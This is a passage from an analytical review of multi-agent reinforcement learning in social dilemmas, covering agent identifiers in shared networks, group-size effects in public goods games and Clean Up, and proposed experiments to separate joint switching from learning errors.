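| Different actions pay | 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Different actions pay | 16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Same action pays | 2 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Same action pays | 16 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

The identifier helped when agents had to act differently, but it recovered only part of the advantage of separate networks. It also made it harder for agents to agree when they all had to do the same thing. In the first game, agents did better with only identifiers as input than with both identifiers and observations. Their gradients were almost at right angles with identifiers alone, but tended to point in opposing directions with both inputs.

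The proposed remedy uses a second network to generate separate weights for each agent from its identifier. In a task where four agents had to spread out to different targets, this design performed as well as separate networks, while the ordinary shared network with identifiers performed poorly.

In a shared Q-table, adding an agent identifier to the input removes all sharing, because each agent then has its own rows, which no other agent updates. A neural network with identifiers still shares some weights, but a separate input for each agent gives that agent its own adjustment to the first hidden layer. On Weng and Lee's lattice, 900 such inputs would add 86,400 weights to the existing 770. A shared network with identifiers is therefore best seen as an intermediate design between full sharing and separate networks.

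### Yamaguchi's three regimes

Yamaguchi's *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tested identifiers with deep Q-learning on a large scale. The agents share one network, although the title calls their learning independent. They move around a square grid towards a single goal, and each earns 1 for reaching it and loses 0.005 per step. Yamaguchi combined four grid sizes with five agent densities, leaving out the largest combination, which gave 19 conditions with 50 runs each.

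One measure was the share of test episodes in which every agent reached the goal. The other was a stability index, which is high when the errors in the network's predictions vary little during training. With identifiers, the results fell into three regimes:

- On small, sparsely populated grids, agents usually all reached the goal, and learning was stable.
- Near the boundary, coordination repeatedly formed and broke down.
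- On large or crowded grids, agents jammed or moved without coordination.

Yamaguchi attributes the boundary to "kernel drift", the non-stationarity that the agents' updates cause. Without identifiers, success and stability hardly changed with density, and the three regimes did not appear. This test covered only the two smaller grids, with 25 runs per condition.

The evidence for distinct regimes is weaker than the number of runs suggests. The cut-off for each measure is the 60th percentile of the tested conditions, so about 40% will exceed it whatever the agents do. The fragile regime consists of conditions close to where the two cut-offs meet. Any gradual decline from good to bad results could be divided this way.

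The success measure also gets harder to meet as the number of agents grows. If each agent independently reached the goal 99% of the time, two agents would both succeed in 98% of episodes, but 128 agents would all succeed in only 28%. Episodes also end when the total reward reaches 80% of the number of agents. If that rule applied during testing, a large group's episode could end before the last agents arrived and would then count as a failure.

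The explanation for what happens without identifiers also has a problem, because Yamaguchi changes the definition of drift from change over time to the difference between one agent's environment and the average. Identical policies can remove that difference, but the environment still changes whenever the shared network does. The paper is also inconsistent about the results. The discussion describes the variation in gradient size without identifiers as low and flat, but the appendix reports much larger gradients and a steep rise in their variation.

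The large effect of identifiers in this task is surprising, because on a nearly empty grid the same rule, such as "walk towards the goal", should work for every agent if agents can see where the goal is. Identifiers might help in a crowd by determining who gives way. The experiment is good evidence that adding them can change how a shared DQN learns, but it does not show why. The task is also not a social dilemma, because an agent that reaches the goal gains nothing from keeping the others away.

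### Unequal roles in a dilemma

In a dilemma, identifiers would let agents that share a network behave differently, so one could clean the river while another harvests apples. The effect on cooperation depends on whether the cleaner has a reason to keep cleaning.

In a simplified two-player cleaning game, apples grow if at least one player cleans. A player who cleans earns 1, and a player who harvests while the other cleans earns 3. If nobody cleans, both earn 0. Without identifiers or other differences in what they see, both players clean with the same probability p, and each earns 4p − 3p² on average, which is at most 1.33 each, or 2.67 together. Selfish learning would tend towards p = 1/3, where cleaning and harvesting earn the same on average and the pair earns 2. With identifiers, one player can always clean and the other always harvest, for a total of 4. Neither would gain by changing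 its action alone, although the cleaner earns much less than the harvester.

If cleaning instead takes so much time that a cleaner earns −0.1, a selfish cleaner would do better to stop, and the identifier doesn't change that. Selfish agents in the full Clean Up game seem closer to this second case, since they left the river dirty and earned nothing. Their positions gave them different observations, so a shared network could have assigned the cleaning to the agent nearest the river even without identifiers.

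In the prisoner's dilemma, the total payoff is highest when both players cooperate, so giving them different roles offers no advantage. Identifiers could even reduce cooperation, because they would in effect give Bertrand and colleagues' two players separate tables, and the players would no longer be sure to switch to cooperation together.

There is no direct evidence on how identifying the acting agent to a shared Q-network affects cooperation. Son and colleagues found that identifiers lowered cooperation among agents with short memories, but those identifiers were for the partner, not the acting agent, and the agents had separate networks. The SocialJax comparison found no difference between shared and separate networks, but it used PPO and did not isolate the effect of identifiers.

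An experimenter could train the same shared DQN with and without identifiers in both the prisoner's dilemma and Clean Up. They should also train a third version with the identifiers shuffled at the start of every episode. It would have as many inputs and weights as the version with fixed identifiers, but no agent could keep a role from one episode to the next. If fixed identifiers raised cooperation and shuffled ones did not, lasting roles would be the likely cause. The experimenter should also report each agent's earnings, because a higher total could come from one agent doing all the cleaning for the rest.

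## How the number of players affects cooperation

Anyone comparing small games with large ones has to work out the payoffs first, because adding players usually changes them.

### What one contributed unit returns

In a public goods game with n players and multiplier r, suppose k of the other players contribute one unit each. A player who also contributes earns r(k + 1)/n − 1, and a player who keeps the unit earns rk/n. The private return on contributing is the difference, r/n − 1, which does not depend on k and is negative when r < n. If everyone contributes, each player earns r − 1, which is positive when r > 1. The game is therefore a social dilemma when 1 < r < n.

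What happens as the group grows depends on what happens to r:

| Players (n) | Multiplier (r) | Private return, r/n − 1 | Each player's gain if all contribute, r − 1 | Contributors needed to break even, n/r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | −0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 (fixed) | −0.8 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 5 (in proportion to n) | −0.5 | 4 | 2 |

If r is fixed, a player loses more by contributing in the larger group, and full cooperation is worth no more than before. If r grows in proportion to n, the loss from contributing stays the same and full cooperation is worth four times as much. Both cases are realistic. A shared catch of fish is like the first, because each extra person makes everyone's share smaller. A street light is closer to the second, because one more passer-by takes no light from the others.

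### Experiments with people

*Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas* (Barcelo and Capraro, 2014) found that group size had opposite effects in two online games, each played once. In a public goods game with r/n fixed at 0.5, people contributed more in groups of 40 than in groups of four. In a many-player prisoner's dilemma, where each person could give up 10 cents to create 30 cents for the others to share, people cooperated less in groups of eleven than in pairs. The evidence for the second effect was weaker (p = 0.04, compared with p = 0.0002 for the public goods game).

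The table explains the first result, at least for people who care about the group. Each unit contributed gives the other players a total of 1.5 units in a group of four and 19.5 in a group of 40, while the contributor loses the same amount in both. In the prisoner's dilemma, the others always receive three times what the cooperator gives up, so their benefit doesn't grow with the size of the group.

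Defecting saves a player exactly 10 cents in both a pair and a group of eleven, so the saving does not fully explain why cooperation fell in the larger group. Barcelo and Capraro treat this game as essentially a public goods game with a constant multiplier r, but in that game the private loss from cooperating grows with the number of players. A cooperator in a larger group has to rely on more people. In a pair, one cooperating partner is enough to make up for the 10 cents, but in a group of eleven, at least four of the ten others have to cooperate. In their preferred model, players estimate the chance that nobody abandons cooperation, which for these payoffs is 67% in a pair and under 2% in a group of eleven. Barcelo and Capraro acknowledge that the model correctly predicts the direction of the effects but not their size.

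Wu, Balliet and colleagues (2020), in *Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes*, ran a cleaner test, with both versions of the same game. They assigned 820 people to groups of 4, 20 or 40, gave each person 20 tokens and let them play once:

| Group size | Multiplier | Private return per token | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 | −0.60 | 13.63 |
| 20 | 1.6 | −0.92 | 11.02 |
| 40 | 1.6 | −0.96 | 12.71 |
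| 20 | 8 | −0.60 | 14.08 |
| 40 | 16 | −0.60 | 13.16 |

Only the 20-person groups with a multiplier of 1.6 differed significantly from the groups of four. People in them cooperated less, as their incentives would predict, and also expected less from the others, which statistically accounted for part of the drop. The private return is nearly the same with 40 players as with 20, so if people followed incentives closely, cooperation would have dropped similarly in groups of 40. Wu and colleagues did not find such a drop. They also did not find the increase that Barcelo and Capraro had reported with r/n fixed, although Wu and colleagues' study had more than twice as many people in each condition.

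The effect can also reverse within one game. In *Group Size Effect on Cooperation in One-Shot Social Dilemmas II*, Capraro and Barcelo (2015) used a public good whose benefit rises quickly with the first contributions and then levels off. Middle-sized groups cooperated most. In terms of the first table, r grows with n up to a point and then stops growing.

### Deep Q-learners in groups of 2 to 1,000

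Tamura and Morita (2024), in *Analysing public goods games using reinforcement learning*, replaced the human players with deep Q-learners. Each agent sees its own last move and the share of the other agents who contributed in the last round, and its network outputs one value for contributing and one for keeping the unit. The agent takes the move with the higher value, except when it explores, which it does less as training goes on. Each group plays 30 games of 20 rounds with a discount factor of 0.9, and the results exclude the first ten games. Tamura and Morita ran 30 to 50 groups for most settings.

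With r/n held fixed, the private return stayed the same as the group grew. Cooperation rose with group size and then levelled off near 50%. With r/n between 0.4 and 0.7, it reached 45% in groups of 12 to 20. Even groups of 1,000 did not exceed about 50%. Larger groups also cooperated more at every discount factor tested, from 0.6 to 0.99.

This resembles what Barcelo and Capraro found in people, but the cause is different. Tamura and Morita attribute it to errors in the learned values, and a rough calculation supports their explanation. Suppose the other players contribute at random half the time. An agent that always keeps its unit earns (r/n)(n − 1)/2 per round on average, and with a discount factor of 0.9, its total value is ten times that. Contributing once reduces its payoff by 1 − r/n. With two players and r/n = 0.2, this reduction is 80% of the total value, which is easy to detect.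 With 20 players and r/n = 0.5, it is about 1%, and a network trained for a few hundred rounds can easily rank two such close values in the wrong order.

Half of these agents cooperate by accident, because they have failed to learn that defecting earns a higher reward, not because they have learned to cooperate. Chance can also explain the groups in which 60% or more cooperated. If 20 agents each chose a move by tossing a coin, about a quarter of such groups would have at least 12 cooperators. Tamura and Morita suggest that groups of about 20, such as school classes or army platoons, might cooperate without rewards or punishment. That doesn't follow from the behavior of agents that can't distinguish the values of the two moves. Longer training would be a simple way to check whether errors explain the cooperation, because cooperation should then fall as the errors shrink.

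With r fixed at 50, Tamura and Morita found no substantial difference between groups of 100 and groups of 1,000. The same calculation predicts this, because contributing once costs less than 0.4% of the total value in both. Size should matter more in small groups. In the first table, contributing once costs 6.7% of the total value with four players and r = 2, 8.9% with ten players and r = 2, and 2.2% with ten players and r = 5. Errors should therefore be rarer in the ten-player game than in the four-player game if r stays at 2, and more common if r rises to 5. Cooperation would then fall in the first case and rise in the second, even if no agent cared about the group. The incentives predict the same changes, so cooperation levels alone could not show whether errors or incentives were responsible.

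Tamura and Morita write that each agent calculates and stores its own Q-values, which suggests separate networks, but they never state whether the agents share weights. Readers could check this in their public code.

Larger groups can also help cooperation without any learned values. In Szolnoki and Perc's *Group-size effects on the evolution of cooperation* (2011), players on a lattice copy players who earn more. In a fully mixed population, cooperators survive only if r, the multiplier on contributions, is at least the group size n. On the lattice they survive at lower values of r, and the r/n they need falls as groups grow. Two settings about equally far below the lattice's survival threshold had r/n = 0.74 with groups of five and 0.24 with groups of 301. Cooperators form clusters that earn enough for others to copy them, and large groups make these clusters stronger. But rare defectors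 earn so much that they can come back and take over.

### Clean Up with three, five and seven agents

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* varies the number of agents in Clean Up, the river-cleaning game. Each agent has its own networks, so a larger group does not mean a larger sharing group. The table gives the group's total return over eight runs, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Agents' objective | 3 agents | 5 agents | 7 agents |
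|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only (plain PPO) | 373 ± 206 | 248 ± 198 | 313 ± 193 |
| Own reward plus a share of the others' rewards | 1,010 ± 19 | 1,530 ± 289 | 2,609 ± 298 |
| Own reward minus a penalty for inequality | 820 ± 37 | 964 ± 107 | 345 ± 296 |

The intervals for plain PPO are too wide for the totals to show a clear trend. The totals also don't show how close the group came to what it could achieve. Agents that valued the others' rewards, whose harvest serves as the benchmark for what was attainable, collected 2.6 times as many apples with seven agents as with three. The selfish agents collected 37% of that benchmark with three agents, 16% with five and 12% with seven. Their return per agent fell from 124 to 50 and then 45, and the worst-off agent's return fell from 48 to about 5.

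This pattern resembles a public goods game with r fixed. The best return per agent is similar at every group size (337, 306 and 373), so full cooperation is worth about the same to each agent. But if all agents are equally likely to eat the apples that cleaning produces, a cleaner gets a third of the benefit in a group of three and a seventh in a group of seven.

I would not lean on the comparison too heavily.

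The three-agent baseline in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* used a different learning rate and shorter batches of play than the five-agent baseline. The effect of the number of players depends heavily on the agents' objective. Agents trained with an inequality penalty did slightly better in groups of five than in groups of three, but their performance collapsed in groups of seven.

The same work includes Escape Room, a game whose incentives give a clearer prediction. About half the agents must pull a lever at the same moment so that the others can leave through a door. Each agent that pulls gets a reward of −1, and each agent that leaves gets 10. Pulling never benefits the agent that does it, whatever the group's size. Plain PPO agents earned about 0 in every group tested, from two to twelve agents.

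### More agents on the lattice

Adding agents to Weng and Lee's lattice does not change the incentives, because each game still has two players. With one shared network and a dilemma strength of 0.25, cooperation fell as exploration increased, following nearly the same curve for 900, 1,600 and 2,500 agents. At low exploration, cooperation was slightly lower in the larger populations.

Weng and Lee explain the small difference by saying that larger populations contain more varied local situations. That is possible, but every position on the lattice is equivalent, so a larger lattice mostly contains more examples of the same situations. The training data offer another explanation. The replay buffer stayed at 90,000 transitions, so it covered less time as the population grew:

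| Agents, all on one network | Players per game | Steps that the buffer spans | Average draws per transition, with one batch per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 2 | 100 | 0.28 |
| 1,600 | 2 | 56 | 0.16 |
| 2,500 | 2 | 36 | 0.10 |

In Weng and Lee's other tests, larger buffers raised cooperation when exploration was weak. A buffer that spans a third of the time might slightly lower cooperation under weak exploration, where the difference appeared. Enlarging the buffer to 250,000 transitions for 2,500 agents would test this.

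The comparison also can't separate population size from sharing-group size, because every added agent adds training data to the shared network. The near-identical curves suggest that neither matters much beyond 900 agents, unless their effects cancel out. An experimenter could enlarge only the sharing group by training one network on four unconnected lattices of 900 agents each, for 3,600 agents in total. To enlarge only the population, they could have the network control all 2,500 agents on one lattice but learn from just 900 of them.

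### Game size and network sharing together

No experiment appears to vary both the number of players in a dilemma and how many of them share a network. SocialJax compares shared and separate networks in games with two to seven agents, but the games also have different rules, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of players. The navigation task with agent identifiers became more crowded as agents were added, but it was not a social dilemma.

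*MAPPO-LCR* (Yang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) comes close to testing this for agents that share a network. It used MAPPO to train 40,000 agents on a lattice with a single shared policy. Each agent takes part in five overlapping public goods games, always with five players. The study did 50 runs for each value of the multiplier r, and every run ended in full defection when r was below 5 and in full cooperation when it was above 5. A player's own return from contributing changes sign at r = 5, so sharing a policy produced no cooperation that a selfish player would not have chosen anyway. This fits the theory for policy-gradient learners, which improve each agent's own return even when all agents share weights.

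Yang and colleagues then added a reward for cooperation in an agent's own neighbourhood, and the switch moved to about r = 4.4. Most of that shift occurs because the agent's own cooperation counts towards the new reward. Cooperating earns it an extra 0.75 per step, while contributing to all five games lowers its payoff from them by 5 − r, so contributing increases its total reward once r exceeds 4.25.

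Deep Q-learning could behave differently, because agents that share a network can switch moves together and then learn from the result. If m of the n players in a game share a network and all start contributing, each one's payoff changes by rm/n − 1, so they gain if m is greater than n/r (the last column of the first table). With r = 2, a four-player game needs more than two sharing players, and a ten-player game needs more than five. With r = 5, the ten-player game needs only more than two. Partial sharing should therefore help least in large games with a fixed multiplier. If all the players share a network, each gains r − 1 from a joint switch, regardless of the size of the game.

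Sharing a network would also change the errors that Tamura and Morita found. Pooling the experience of n agents gives the network n times as much data, which should make it better at learning that defection earns an agent more reward. But the remaining errors would no longer be independent, because all agents that see the same thing would make the same mistake. If they switched to contributing by mistake, they would do so together and be rewarded, so the switch might last. The extra data lowers cooperation and the shared errors raise it, and existing results don't show which effect is stronger.

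An experiment with 40 agents would be enough to test whether joint switching explains the effect of game size on cooperation. Each round, the experimenter could divide the agents at random into games of 4, 10 or 20 players, keeping the population constant. Each version would run with a single shared network and with 40 separate ones, both with r fixed and with r/n fixed, and every network would get the same amount of training data. If larger games raised cooperation to about 50% with separate networks but well above that with a shared one, joint switching would be the likely reason. If agents cooperated less with a shared network, the explanation would have to lie in how their moves are linked, because equal training data would rule out more accurate learning of the payoffs.
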